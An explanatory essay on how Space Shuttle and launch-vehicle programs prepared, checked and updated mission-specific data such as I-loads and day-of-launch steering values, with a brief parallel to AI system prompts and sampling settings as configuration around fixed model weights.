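# Mission-specific data as a hazard in Shuttle and launch-vehicle software, and the parallel with AI system prompts and settings

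## Frozen code and the data that changes for each flight

Mission-specific data are the numbers that engineers load into a rocket's or spacecraft's flight software for one flight, while the program that reads them stays the same. For the Titan IV rocket that lifted off from Cape Canaveral on April 30, 1999, an engineer had typed one of those numbers as -0.1992476 instead of -1.992476. The error left a US military Milstar communications satellite in a uselessly low orbit. Nancy Leveson, in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, puts the cost at about $800 million for the satellite and a further $433 million for the launcher.

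The number was a constant in the navigation unit of the Centaur, the rocket's upper stage. An early Aviation Week report was headlined *Air Force cites bad Centaur software in Milstar loss*, but its opening sentence more accurately described the fault as an incorrect parameter. As Leveson points out, the program worked as designed on the figures it received. A programmer could therefore have read all of the code without finding the mistake.

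Frozen code is code that its owner has verified, released and closed to change except through formal approval. Configuration data are values or text that change how a system behaves without changing its code. Civil aviation makes the same distinction in DO-178C, the standard that makers of airborne software follow for certification. It has a category called the parameter data item, which is a data set that influences the software's behavior without changing the executable code and is recorded separately. According to *PDI's*, a guide by the consultancy AFuzion, the previous edition of the standard had no provision for such data. The European regulator EASA calls it "configuration data" in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

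On the Space Shuttle, a value set in the flight software for a particular mission or vehicle, such as a steering target or a mass, was usually called an I-load, short for initialization load. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), an outside review for NASA, describes I-loads as "not strictly a part of the flight software", although the software would not run properly without them. The reviewing committee also did not assess how NASA determined, controlled and tested these values. This was a choice of scope, not a criticism of NASA, but it shows how easily a careful review of software can leave out the values set in it.

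### Why flight programs keep the two apart

*Space Shuttle Ascent Flight Design Process*, by Picka and Glenn, lists what could vary dramatically from one Shuttle mission to the next: the height and tilt of the orbit, the propellant load, the vehicle's weight and balance, and the launch environment. Each of these could change the path to orbit and the plans for aborting during ascent, so engineers submitted about 10,050 I-loads for a single mission.

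NASA issued a new release of the code about once a year and flew several missions on it, adding each mission's data afterwards in a step engineers call reconfiguration. Writing the new figures into the program for each flight and treating the result as new software would have been far too slow. According to NASA's verification requirements of November 1991, reprinted by the National Research Council, defining a new release takes about three months, developing and testing it about 16, and preparing the first mission to use it about nine more, or about 28 months in total. An account on AgileConnection, a software-engineering site, puts the cycle at 36 months, including the time an engineer needed to win approval for an idea. By Picka and Glenn's figures, the program flew ten missions between June 1995 and June 1996. NASA did develop several releases in parallel, but each needed its own test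 campaign.

Risk, like schedule, is a reason to freeze the code. Any change can break something that worked, and the old test results apply only to the previous version. If the code stays frozen, evidence about it can build up. When one crew finds a fault in orbit, the next crew can plan around it because both fly the same release.

Changing data also took work. For much of the Shuttle program, a late change to most I-loads meant formally submitting the new values, having other engineers verify them, rebuilding that flight's software and testing it again.

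The same arrangement exists in airliner production. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), a users' group discussion paper with no regulatory force, describes an engine controller that measures outside air pressure to work out fuel flow. Pressure sensors differ slightly, so the manufacturer calibrates each one and loads a table of corrections for that unit. An error in the sensor can make the engine flame out. Nobody can check all the tables when the design is certified, because there could be thousands of them and most do not exist yet. The certifiers see the size of the table, the permitted range of its entries and the software running with one or a few sample tables, and the rest depends on what happens in the factory.

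### What a test with one set of data can establish

It helps to write the behavior of such a system as a function of three things:

y = F(c, d, x)

In y = F(c, d, x), c is the code, d the configuration data, x the input that arrives during operation (sensor readings, commands) and y what the system does. A test campaign holds c fixed, picks one set of data d₁ and tries many inputs. If every run goes well, the testers know that F(c, d₁, x) is acceptable for those inputs. The next flight uses d₂, so its behavior is F(c, d₂, x), a different function of x that the earlier runs did not test.

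A toy program makes the point concrete. Suppose that one line of code smooths a sensor signal by computing

new output = a × old output + new reading

with the number a supplied as data. Let a single disturbance of size 1 enter and follow it for a hundred steps. With a = 0.95 it shrinks to about 0.006, and the program looks well behaved. With a = 1.05 it grows to about 131. The line of code is identical in both runs. A tester could try a million different signals at 0.95 and never see the growth, because the growth belongs to the data.

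Analysis can sometimes prove a property of a program for every permitted value at once. For this toy program, algebra proves that disturbances die out whenever a lies strictly between -1 and 1, so checking that a is in that range would ensure stability, though not that the smoothing is what was intended. Such proofs get much harder when thousands of values interact. Testing every combination beforehand is impractical too. If each of the Shuttle's 10,050 I-loads had only two possible settings, there would be roughly 10 to the power 3,025 combinations. Many I-loads are unrelated and many combinations would never fly, so fewer tests would be needed, but the number would have to be vastly smaller before exhaustive testing became feasible.

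The remaining option is as-flown testing, which means waiting until the data for a flight exist and then testing the code with exactly those data. It tests only the combination that will fly next, without trying to prove that the code is safe with all possible data.

### Four questions a check can answer

As-flown testing is expensive, and it is only one of at least four things people mean when they say they have "checked" a number.

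| Question | Typical check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the value in range? | Range check: compare it with a lower and an upper limit | Every other value between the limits would also pass |
| Do the stored copies match? | Bit-by-bit comparison of two copies | Both copies may contain the same mistake |
| Is it the intended value? | Comparison with the designer's original figure | The original figure may be wrong |
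| Does the whole system behave well with it? | As-flown testing, in simulation or on real hardware | Conditions that the test left out |

If a clerk enters 14,200 kilograms for a payload that weighs 12,400, the entry will pass a range check with limits of zero and 25,000. Comparing later copies of the file with the original won't reveal the error either, because they all contain the same wrong number. Someone who checks the entry against the weighing record will see the mistake.

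Whether the full simulation catches the error depends on where the simulator gets its own payload mass. If it reads the clerk's file, the simulated rocket carries 14,200 kilograms, the guidance software expects 14,200 kilograms, and the flight goes well. If it takes the mass from the weighing record, the rocket and the software disagree, and the test may expose the error. A system test can therefore catch such errors only to the extent that the simulator's data come from an independent source. It can also miss small errors, which the vehicle may tolerate in the test but not under worse flight conditions.

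Entering the intended number doesn't guarantee a good flight either. If the designer miscalculated the figure and the typist copied it correctly, asking the fourth question is the only way to find the error. Conversely, a typing error in the last decimal place may be harmless, and the value should then pass the system test even though nobody intended it.

Aviation practice recognizes most of these distinctions. Under DO-178C, as quoted in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's 2022 paper on the standard's two objectives for parameter data, a developer should show that each data element has the correct value, fits its defined attributes and is consistent with the other elements. Consistency is a useful addition to the table because two values can each look fine but contradict each other, such as a payload mass and a total vehicle mass too small to include it. For the more critical classes of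 software, the developer must also produce evidence that the checking covered every element in the file.

Engineers in the field also know that range checks can miss errors. In the Forum for Aeronautical Software's example of a flight control system, the program checks that its adjustment data are valid, but an error within the valid range could still affect safety. The wrong Centaur constant passed both a range check and a bit-by-bit comparison. On the fourth question, NASA's *SWE-193*, one of the agency's software engineering requirements, obliges project managers to develop acceptance tests for loaded or uplinked data, rules and code that affect how the software behaves.

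### Verification, validation and independence

Engineers sort these checks under two older headings, verification and validation. The National Research Council defines verification as proving that the software matches its specification, and validation as proving that the system meets its operational goals. The council adds that practitioners no longer try to separate the two and speak of "V&V" as one activity. The distinction is still useful for configuration data, because the first three questions in the table compare a value only with something already written down and so cannot catch an error in that source. Only the fourth checks the value against the purpose of the flight.

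Independent verification and validation, or IV&V, is the checking of software by an organization other than its developer. The council breaks independence into three parts. Technical independence means the checkers did not help develop the software, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Managerial independence means they decide for themselves what to examine and how. Financial independence means the developer's side does not control their budget. A team can have some of these without the others. The council also describes a weak, "embedded" form, in which the checkers work inside the developer's organization, report to the same managers and have none of the three.

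US Air Force representatives told the council's committee that IV&V caught errors that would otherwise have been missed. But they also said that the further the checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to arrive.

The requirement about tools matters most for data. If the two sides must share a tool, the council wants the checkers to test it, because a common tool can mask errors in the software under examination. A shared file of numbers can also mask errors. If two companies copy a constant from the same list, their checks of that constant are not independent, even if the companies have separate managers, budgets and simulators.

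### The same division in AI systems

A large language model also has a fixed part and a part that people change. The fixed part is its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that the model learned in training and that stay the same while a released version is in use. The changeable part is configuration data, such as the system prompt and sampling settings. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's message to instruct the model, for example about its tone or subjects to avoid. Sampling settings are numbers that control how the next word is picked from the model's probabilities. One of them, temperature, sharpens or flattens those probabilities. If the model gives one word 80 percent and the only other candidate 20 percent at a temperature of 1, the split becomes about 94 to 6 at a temperature of 0.5 and 67 to 33 at a temperature of 2. Another setting,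 top-p, limits the choice to the most likely words, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a set total.

In the notation above, the weights are c, the system prompt and sampling settings are d, and the user's message is x. Serving software, which runs the weights and handle many users' requests at once, fits less neatly. It is code, but its operators can revise it without changing the weights, so, like d, it may have changed since the model was tested. The argument about d₁ and d₂ also applies here, so good results with one system prompt are not observations of the model under another. An operator who edits a sentence of that prompt changes what the system does without changing the tested weights, much as the engineer who typed the Centaur constant changed what the rocket did without changing its tested code. Which of the checks that spaceflight engineers built around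 their data would catch a wrong prompt or setting, and where does the comparison fail?

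## How the Shuttle prepared and checked the data for each mission

IBM wrote the Shuttle's primary flight software, and Rockwell International wrote a separate backup program. The two companies delivered them in yearly releases, which NASA called Operational Increments, and an operations contractor in Houston then reconfigured the release for each mission. According to the National Research Council, this contractor added the I-loads, telemetry formats, payload data and any late code patches, and produced a single load for the orbiter's computers.

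Both the primary and the backup software needed their data prepared and checked before every flight. The trajectory changed from one mission to the next, and *Spacecraft Avionics Software development then and now* (Mangieri, Garman and Vice, 2012) also describes differences in the orbiters' weight, balance and sometimes equipment, and in the payloads that the computers had to support in orbit. On some military flights the trajectory figures were secret, which made the work much harder.

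A single mission had roughly 10,050 I-loads. The ascent design team owned about 1,650 of them, or 16 percent, including a large part of the trajectory values that changed from flight to flight. These figures come from Picka and Glenn, who both worked on ascent design, and describe the later years of the program. DeMasie and Muratore reported a total of over 6,000 mission-specific parameters per flight in *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems In-Flight Software Testing*, a paper apparently from around 1990. The number may have grown, or the two totals may cover different things.

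### Choosing and approving the values

The ascent team had about seven weeks to design and check its values, and the rest of the flight's preparation waited for the result. Because some values depended on others, the team worked in sequence. Engineers first set the I-loads for a flight in which nothing fails. They then set the values for intact aborts, which would bring the crew and orbiter back safely after a failure, then those for the more desperate contingency aborts, and finally those used by the cockpit displays.

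The engineers checked their choices by simulating many ascents, varying when a main engine failed, the landing site, and whether engines failed together or one after another. Automated tools compared the simulated flights with the vehicle's certified limits. A pass was evidence that the Shuttle would behave acceptably with these values, but it couldn't establish that each value was the intended one, since a somewhat wrong number can still produce an acceptable flight. Picka and Glenn advise future programs to run the full range of cases where computing power allows, rather than a few that seem representative, because doing so can expose gaps in verification early.

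The team then submitted its values to the Shuttle program. The formal procedure appears in NSTS 08271, NASA's verification requirements of November 1991, which the National Research Council reprinted. Engineers wrote mission-specific values into data change requests, which a software control board approved or rejected at weekly meetings. Before approval, each I-load's owner (whoever was responsible for that value) had to audit it.

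This audit comes closer than any other step in the 1991 procedure to checking whether the number is the intended one. But the document describes the audits in a single sentence, which doesn't specify whether an owner should recalculate the value or just compare it with the design notes. If the design notes are wrong, only recalculating would help.

In 1998 NASA made the ascent team a co-owner of its I-loads with the organization that integrated the Shuttle's systems, and the team gained a post called I-Load Owner. Picka and Glenn credit this arrangement with bringing operational experience into decisions about the data, and they think it also helped the team keep good engineers.

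### Building the load twice

The 1991 requirements set two main cycles. The operations contractor built an engineering load 161 days before launch and a flight load 77 days before. After the flight load was ready, the owners audited their I-loads again, presumably to confirm that it contained the values they had approved.

IBM and Rockwell repeated the work in parallel. An IBM group separate from the software's developers built the primary load from the same release and the same mission data, and Rockwell staff in Downey, California, did the same for the backup. Both groups compared their results with the operations contractor's load bit by bit and reported any unexpected difference to a control board. For data about the vehicle's cargo systems, the duplication started earlier, with IBM and the operations contractor each checking the source inputs, the syntax and the consistency of their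 products before comparing them.

Comparing two separately built loads is a better check than comparing a file with its own copy. If someone at the operations contractor used an old file, or a processing step dropped a value, the other builder would probably not make the same mistake, and the two loads would differ. But two builders who start from the same wrong I-load will produce identical loads, so a match is no evidence that the approved data were right.

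The builders also shared tools. IBM and Rockwell developed and maintained all the software tools that could affect a mission load, and they supplied the operations contractor's build tools. A fault in one of those tools could have put the same error into both loads. In 1993 the operations contractor was also a division of Rockwell, so both builders of the backup software belonged to the same corporation.

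The operations contractor finally combined the primary, backup and engine-control software into one master load, and IBM assembled its own master load for another comparison. Copies of the contractor's version went to the avionics laboratory, the crew simulator and the Kennedy Space Center, as well as to the orbiter. The people testing and training for a mission worked with the load that was due to fly, except on one engineering simulator, which used a Fortran equivalent.

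### Testing with the real mission data

The operations contractor and IBM ran what NASA called Level 8 tests on the 77-day load, with the mission's own I-loads in place. These tested the software as it would fly, at least in simulation. Lower levels had tested the code during development.

The tests used real flight computers connected to a mainframe that simulated the rest of the Shuttle. Mangieri and colleagues explain that a special interface let the mainframe stop and restart the flight computers, so that the simulation could keep up and engineers could extract data from the running software. As a result, these tests never ran in real time, and engineers had to script the scenarios in advance. IBM and the operations contractor used similar but not identical test cases.

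DeMasie and Muratore report that more than 40 people took part in the work, with over 77 days of testing scheduled for a flight. Engineers went through stacks of paper plots with pencil and straightedge, measuring slopes and looking for curves that crossed a permitted limit. Most test cases produced few anomalies, and the two authors compare the routine to an airline pilot's, "99 percent boredom and 1 percent terror." Turnover among the engineers was extremely high. NASA was introducing a program called the Criteria Checker, which applied the written limits to the plots automatically, and it expected the new tools to cut the testing time to 56 days.

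Level 8 tested whether the whole system behaved well with the mission's data. In practice, much of this testing relied on range checks of the results, so a wrong I-load could pass if it shifted a curve without pushing it over a limit.

Under the 1991 requirements, preparing a mission's data also included supplying the simulator's starting conditions and model data. IBM and the operations contractor received the same test conditions but each prepared its own simulator load, so comparing the two loads could catch a preparation mistake. But an error in the source data, such as a wrong payload mass, could have entered both the I-loads and the simulator and gone unnoticed.

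Engineers at the Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory ran the load in real time with flight hardware and compared the results with predictions from independent offline simulations. They also ran the primary and backup programs through the same ascents and descents and compared the two at key points. Because different organizations had written the programs, a disagreement was a useful sign of a coding error. However, the programs could still agree if both had received the same wrong I-load.

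Astronauts also tested the load during training. NASA didn't count the mission simulator as a formal verification tool, but crews sometimes found errors there that the formal tests had missed. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, describes a session on September 30, 1981, when the crew of the second Shuttle flight was practicing an emergency landing in Spain and all four primary computers froze. The cause was an error in the code, not in an I-load, and it had already flown on the first mission. It was triggered only if the software detected the failure of the third main engine between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after that of the second. A wrong I-load for a rare abort could stay hidden for the same reason, because no test used it under the conditions where it mattered.

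### Readiness reviews and the memory dump

About three weeks before launch, NASA held a software readiness review, where engineers went over the Level 8 results and any open problems. A flight readiness review for the whole Shuttle followed a week later, with another session about two days before launch. Every organization that had prepared software for the flight had to certify that it knew of no problem that threatened safety or the mission. The reviews made sure that someone dealt with the problems testers had found. They didn't check the values again, so an organization could honestly certify a load containing a wrong number that no one had noticed.

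Five days before launch, the contractors made a last bit-by-bit comparison of the orbiter's software. The flight computers loaded their programs from magnetic tape in devices called mass memory units. The contractors read out the contents of these units, then the operations contractor compared them with its own mission load and IBM compared them with the load it had built in parallel. Someone had to explain every difference before the Shuttle program would authorize the flight.

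A comparison that uses the orbiter's actual memory catches errors that no test in Houston can, such as a damaged tape, the wrong mission's load or an unapproved change, but it shows only that the stored copies match. NASA's (2009) charts for the STS-119 readiness review still list this check, with a supplementary load processed ten days before launch and a memory dump and comparison five days before.

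### How the schedule changed

The dates above come from the 1991 requirements. Picka and Glenn, looking back in 2011, give two other schedules, which focus more on the design of the ascent data and the start of training than on the building of the load. The "base" template is a typical schedule from late in the program. The template for flights to the International Space Station came from an effort between 1998 and 2002 to make planning more flexible.

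| Milestone, in days before launch | 1991 requirements | Base template | Space station template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground rules for the ascent design | – | 288 | 178 |
| I-loads submitted | – | 233 | 128 |
| I-loads approved | – | 210 | 105 |
| Engineering load | 161 | – | – |
| Loads released for the crew simulator and Mission Control | – | 127 | 29 |
| Flight load | 77 | – | – |
| Software readiness review | about 21 | – | – |
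| Memory dump and comparison | 5 | – | – |

The columns don't combine into one timetable. On the space station template, for example, the program approved the I-loads 105 days before launch, so a load built 161 days before launch could not have contained them.

NASA started the design 110 days later because early values became outdated. Payloads gained weight, launches slipped and landing sites changed, and each change could force the ascent team to reassess its work and sometimes to patch I-loads that the board had already approved. The team also shortened the design period from seven weeks to no more than five by starting from suitable existing values and removing handoffs and quality checks that it considered redundant.

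The later schedule left less time in which crew training might expose a fault in a mission's own ascent or entry values. On the base template, crews could train with mission-specific data from 126 days before launch, but on the space station template they used standardized data until 28 days before launch. However, fewer late changes also meant fewer chances to introduce a mistake, and the formal tests didn't depend on the crew's training, so it isn't clear whether the risk of a wrong I-load went up or down overall.

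### One I-load on the way to STS-130

An I-load named MASS_OMS shows how a wrong value could get through several of these checks. It was the mass that the ascent autopilot used for the orbital maneuvering system, a set of smaller engines with their own propellant. The autopilot used this and other figures to track the center of gravity as the vehicle grew lighter and to adjust the angle of the main engines to suit. The plan for STS-130, which flew in February 2010, was to fire the maneuvering engines during the ascent as well, so the designer had to subtract the propellant this burn would use.

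The team initially submitted 707.40 slugs (a slug is about 14.6 kilograms) when the right figure was 587.06. The submitted value was about 20 percent, or roughly 1,760 kilograms, too high. *Non-Optimal SSME Trim OMS Mass I-Load Selection* (2009), a set of slides from the flight design organization, reconstructs how this happened.

A software tool calculated the I-load and was supposed to read the burn size from a propellant data file. An engineer ran it one day before that file arrived. Workload and unclear procedures contributed to the mistake. The tool still produced a normal-looking result, and its output didn't warn the engineer that the data was missing.

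The next day the engineer entered the burn into the trajectory simulation by hand, as standard procedure required. This made the simulated flight valid but helped hide the error, because the simulation now included a burn that the I-load calculation had left out. When an updated propellant file arrived later, the engineer compared it with the earlier one. The two matched, so there seemed to be no reason to run the tool again.

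The quality checks did not reveal the error either. The simulated trajectories stayed within approved tolerances, so 707.40 passed the standard criteria. The procedures included optional instructions for calculating the value by hand, but nobody followed them. Engineers found the calculation complicated and generally saw little point in repeating the tool's work. This case supports Picka and Glenn's warning against "single pushbutton" design processes and their recommendation of checkpoints where an engineer can step in.

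Boeing's engineers caught the mistake when they independently assessed the I-loads between submission and approval, a period of 23 days on both of the later templates. They had calculated the value themselves and questioned the submitted one. The flight design team recalculated it, got a figure close to Boeing's and submitted the correction. The control board approved the mission's I-loads on May 21, 2009, as originally scheduled.

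If the later steps still followed the 1991 procedure, the corrected value then went into both builds, through Level 8 and onto the orbiter's tapes. The wrong value, 707.40, would probably have passed through the same steps undetected. Both builders would have started from it, so their loads would have matched. Level 8 might well have passed it too, since that value had already produced trajectories within limits. Five days before launch, the orbiter's memory would have matched both reference loads. The owner's audit after the build might have caught the error, but only if the owner had recalculated the figure.

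Boeing's calculation worked because it didn't start from the number under test. The case is weaker evidence that the process prevented disasters. *Non-Optimal SSME Trim OMS Mass I-Load Selection* reports that the trajectory results indicated the original value would have been acceptable to fly, and argues that the amount of checking made an unflyable value unlikely to reach submission. That is plausible for a value that strongly affects the simulated flight, but the MASS_OMS error also shows that a simulation can use correct information that never reached the I-load.

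The flight design team changed the tool to alert the user when the propellant file was missing. The team also decided to run the calculation twice, once after each delivery of propellant data, and to have engineers write key inputs into blanks on a checklist. Having to write down the figure makes it harder to tick off a step whose input never arrived.

### Impact forms and anomaly reports

The slides on STS-130 include the number of an anomaly report, the form that flight designers used when something didn't go as planned. An engineer could open one with just a description of the problem and some basic tracking information. Closing one was harder, because the team had to correct the immediate fault and finish a longer-term action to stop it from recurring. Picka and Glenn believe that large problems were rare because the team took small ones seriously.

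A separate system dealt with changes before they caused trouble. When an engineer learned of a change anywhere in the Shuttle program that might affect the ascent team's work, a Design Impact Form went to the lead engineers of each technical discipline. A checklist prompted them to consider things such as their procedures, software and training materials. Their answers went into a database, and the team tracked the resulting tasks to completion.

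The leads could see one another's answers, which helped them find indirect effects. For instance, if the abort specialists changed a product, the range safety specialists might have to change theirs. A new model of the main engines could require redesigning guidance values that depended on engine performance. When NASA added Istres, in France, as an emergency landing site, the ascent team needed new I-loads, trajectories, software tools and procedures. The database held thousands of records from 1994 to 2011.

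This system could catch an error that the two parallel builds could not. A value may be correct when its designer calculates it but wrong by the time of the flight because something else has changed, and both builders would then load the same outdated value. The impact forms gave the team a way to notice that a value needed rechecking, provided that someone recognized the change as relevant.

Picka and Glenn also recommend quality checks when data are transferred, to establish that the data are correct, that the transfer succeeded and that the data apply to the mission at hand. The last check is easy to overlook, because a value that was correct for the previous flight can be wrong for the current one. They advise against derived I-loads, which engineers calculate from other I-loads before sending them to the flight software. Derived I-loads initially reduced the amount of onboard code, but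 they led to more audits and more work verifying patches.

### How often were I-loads wrong?

Errors in the Shuttle's code are much better documented than errors in its data. The National Research Council found that IBM's internal checks caught about 80 percent of errors before the company built a new release and 98 percent before the first delivery. Between 1981 and the council's 1993 report, engineers recorded 16 errors in released versions that could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed its crew. Eight were in code that flew, but none had any observed effect in flight.

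The council gives no comparable figures for I-loads, and its committee says only in a footnote that it had not considered how NASA chose and tested them. This is a little surprising, because the committee's assignment ran from the first requirements to the final loading of the machine, and the report's main text lists the "preparation of mission-specific software and data" among the subjects the committee addressed. The committee probably looked at how contractors assembled and loaded a mission's software but not at how engineers chose the numbers or knew that they were right. Its generally favorable verdict on the Shuttle's software process doesn't cover the I-loads.

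The committee criticized code inspections because inspectors checked that a module's design matched its requirements but generally didn't ask whether the requirements were correct. In 1992, during a mission to retrieve an Intelsat satellite, the Shuttle Endeavour's rendezvous software failed to produce a solution when the crew needed one, because some variables had limited arithmetic precision. The requirements specified that precision, so a senior member of IBM's technical staff could say afterwards that the company had coded the software properly and that it had passed its tests. The same criticism probably applies to data, because an I-load can match its approved change request and still be wrong.

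Neither of the two Shuttle losses, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, came from a wrong I-load. The fault in command data on STS-126 in 2008 came from a code change that moved the data in memory. Still, other wrong values could have flown without anyone noticing, because the trajectories for STS-130 stayed within limits even with one mass about 20 percent too high. Picka and Glenn report hundreds of anomalies over the years, only a handful of them serious, but they don't separate wrong I-loads from other problems, so their total doesn't give an error rate for I-loads.

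## Shuttle data changed on launch day

On the morning of September 29, 1988, NASA held the countdown of the Space Shuttle Discovery partly because the winds over Florida were too light. The mission, STS-26, was the first since the loss of Challenger. The onboard computers had little memory, so engineers had assumed typical autumn winds when they chose the steering values to load. Weather balloons were instead finding conditions closer to summer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Flight of the Shuttle Discovery*, the winds between 30,000 and 40,000 feet were also blowing from the wrong directions.

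Light winds mattered because the Shuttle flew the first part of its ascent from a fixed table of steering commands. If the table allowed for a crosswind that wasn't there, the vehicle would meet the air at the wrong angle. At 1,500 feet per second, a crosswind error of 50 feet per second shifts the angle by about 1.9 degrees.

The wings were sensitive to such errors. In *Shuttle Program Loads Integration*, Bernstein, James and colleagues trace part of this sensitivity to a beam on the external fuel tank, which produced a shock wave on the wing that the orbiter's designers had not anticipated. NASA decided against a redesign and instead flew the ascent at a more negative angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), so protecting the wings depended partly on the steering data.

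Seventy minutes before launch, the predicted loads exceeded the permitted values by 2.0 percent at a point on the right wing and 2.7 percent on the left, according to NASA's *STS-26 National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1989). The wings could still withstand these loads. A NASA manager told the Los Angeles Times that the agency built them to take 140 percent of the permitted load.

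Engineers found the problem by simulating the ascent with that morning's wind. Comparing the loaded values with the designers' figures or with another copy would not have revealed it, because the values were the ones NASA had intended.

Engineers could not correct the data in time because reprogramming the computers would have taken two days, according to NASASpaceflight (2018), and the normal autumn winds might have returned by then. Instead, they spent the night reexamining the limit. Thomas Utsman, a senior manager at the Kennedy Space Center, said they had found 4 to 5 percent more structural margin than expected (*Hopes soar with shuttle*, The Christian Science Monitor). NASA's mission report gives a slightly different explanation, that an existing stress analysis for similar winds showed the wings were safe.

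Managers waived the limit and Discovery lifted off 1 hour and 38 minutes late. NASA's *STS-26* page attributes the delay to the winds and to fuses in two of the crew's pressure suits.

Utsman insisted that the waiver rested on engineering analysis, not judgment, and the extra margin he described was larger than the overrun. Still, the engineers recalculated the wing's strength when they already knew that the old figure might stop the launch. Changing the steering would have been better.

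### New steering from that day's wind

NASA later changed Shuttle data on launch day through a process called the Day-of-Launch I-Load Update, or DOLILU. By the Shuttle's retirement in 2011, the agency had used it for almost twenty years. Harrington's *Space Shuttle Day-of-Launch Trajectory Design Operations* counts 66 consecutive launches that used the same method, each with 85 values that engineers designed on launch day.

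DOLILU covered the first stage of flight, from liftoff until the Shuttle dropped its solid rocket boosters. During that stage, the onboard guidance just followed the table. Afterward, it repeatedly recalculated its path to the target, so it could correct for earlier errors.

The work started when Air Force staff at Cape Canaveral released a Jimsphere, a reflective balloon two meters across, and tracked it by radar. It took about 65 minutes to reach 58,000 feet and gave the wind's speed and direction every 100 feet. A GPS-tracked balloon followed two minutes after the first as a backup.

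The staff removed faulty readings and filled the gaps by interpolation. If they had to remove more than three readings in a row, they rejected the whole profile, because the missing stretch might contain a wind feature that would have stopped the launch. Decker and Leach explain in *Assessment of atmospheric winds aloft during NASA Space Shuttle Program day-of-launch operations* that a team at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center also compared the balloon's wind readings with those from a ground-based radar and a different type of balloon, and with 150 past profiles for the same month.

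Engineers in Houston then designed the steering in two steps. They aimed for an angle of attack of -4 degrees, no sideslip and a peak air pressure near a set target, which was lower in winter because winter winds vary more. First, a fairly simple simulation produced the throttle settings and an initial version of the steering, using wind data smoothed to remove small features that would probably be gone by launch. A more detailed simulation then adjusted the steering using the unsmoothed wind data, so that the remaining disturbances fell evenly around the target angles. The result was a table of pitch and yaw commands for thirty speeds.

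### Checking the new values

About 150 rules had to be satisfied before the Shuttle could launch. Forty-two of them were structural load indicators, simple formulas that estimated the load at a critical point on the vehicle from simulation results. They replaced a full structural analysis, which there was no time to run on launch day. Other rules limited the steering angles at each speed, how fast the vehicle could rotate and how far the engines could throttle.

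A predicted load just below its limit was not good enough, because the wind would keep changing. For each load indicator the engineers calculated

margin = limit − (predicted load + √(w² + s² + g²))

where w allows for changes in the wind before launch, s for variation in the vehicle's own systems and g for gusts. Taking the square root of the summed squares gives a smaller total than adding the three directly, since all three are unlikely to be at their worst together. Suppose that the limit is 100, the predicted load 90 and the allowances 6, 3 and 2. The square root is then 7 and the margin is 3, so the launch can go ahead. With a predicted load of 94 the margin is -1 and the Shuttle stays on the ground, even though 94 is below the limit.

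To set w, the allowance for wind changes after the steering was designed, NASA engineers collected 1,000 pairs of past wind profiles, measured about two hours or three and a half hours apart. For each pair, they designed steering for the earlier wind, simulated a flight through the later one and recorded how the margin changed. They made the allowance large enough to keep the vehicle within its limits 99 percent of the time.

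A separate verification team repeated the assessment. The team was at Boeing, according to Harrington's *Space Shuttle Day-of-Launch Trajectory Design and Verification Operational Concepts* (2010). It had its own managers and facilities, received the balloon data directly from the Cape, and used software it had written independently. The two teams' margins had to agree within set tolerances.

This arrangement could catch a programming error in Houston or a file damaged on the way there. It was less likely to catch a mistake in the requirements, because both teams wrote their software from the same requirements. A bad balloon reading could also mislead both teams, so Marshall's comparison with other instruments was important.

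The engineer in charge, the Loads and DOLILU Officer, also checked whether the results made physical sense. The checklist in NASA's *LDO Console Handbook* (2004) has small sketches of the throttle setting over time, with a wide dip for a headwind and a narrow one for a tailwind. A narrow dip on a day with a strong headwind would give the engineer a reason to question the results, even if every value was in range.

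### The countdown

The teams repeated the cycle roughly every hour from about six hours before liftoff, but the balloons served different purposes.

| Balloon released before launch (hours:minutes) | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| 6:15 | Check the whole system; provide a second backup design |
| 4:50 | Design the steering that the Shuttle will normally fly |
| 3:35 | Provide the first backup design; check the loads again |
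| 2:20 | Make the final check of structural loads |
| 1:08 | Check the roll maneuver just after liftoff |
| 0:50 | Provide a backup check of the roll |

About 90 minutes before launch, Mission Control sent the new values to the orbiter on the pad. This uplink overwrote the corresponding values in the onboard software. Controllers then read back the computers' memory and compared it with the original file. The uplink and comparison took about half an hour. The independent team agreed with Houston on the design of the values, but it did not receive the readback and so could not check that they had reached the orbiter correctly.

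The computers stopped accepting these uplinks about an hour before launch, and the process allowed only one set of values per launch attempt. The balloon released at 2:20 was still rising during the uplink, so its results could stop the launch but not improve the steering. The Loads and DOLILU Officer gave the final go or no-go 30 minutes before liftoff.

The wind measurement used to design the Shuttle's steering was almost five hours old by liftoff. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA added a check that compared this measurement with a current one, often from a radar that measured the whole wind profile every five minutes. Engineers could run the check until about 15 minutes before launch, and the Shuttle did not launch if the difference was too large.

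To estimate the benefit of DOLILU, engineers ran the process on 150 recorded wind profiles for each month and counted how many passed. In February, at least 90 percent passed. With steering designed for the average February wind, only about 30 percent would have passed, so managers would have faced the STS-26 problem on most February mornings. In July, almost every profile passed with DOLILU.

### From patches to uplinks

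For most of the Shuttle program, very few I-loads could be changed this way. Picka and Glenn list the ascent values that could be uplinked as the first-stage steering and throttle settings, the measured winds, and some targets for the orbital plane and the burn that put the Shuttle into orbit. Changing anything else in the mission load, which contractors had built and tested weeks earlier, required an I-load patch.

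A patch had to go back through approval, a rebuild and tests in two laboratories. Ordinary events could make a patch necessary. A launch could slip into a new calendar year, which changed time-dependent navigation values, an airport could redesignate an emergency runway, or a payload could gain weight. Before STS-91, engineers studied the effect of leaving off a secondary payload of about 7,000 pounds.

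Three releases of the flight software widened the set of values open to uplink:

- OI-26 let the Shuttle gain performance by firing its orbital maneuvering engines during the second stage of ascent. Controllers could uplink the length of that burn and the values for similar burns during an abort to orbit.
- OI-28 added the vehicle masses used by guidance, the limits on main-engine throttle and the timing of propellant dumps during aborts.
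- OI-29 added the target speed and flight angle at main-engine cutoff, along with important guidance values for several kinds of abort.

STS-110, launched on April 8, 2002, was the first mission with the full set. The timing was good because unplanned patches to these values had peaked in 2001.

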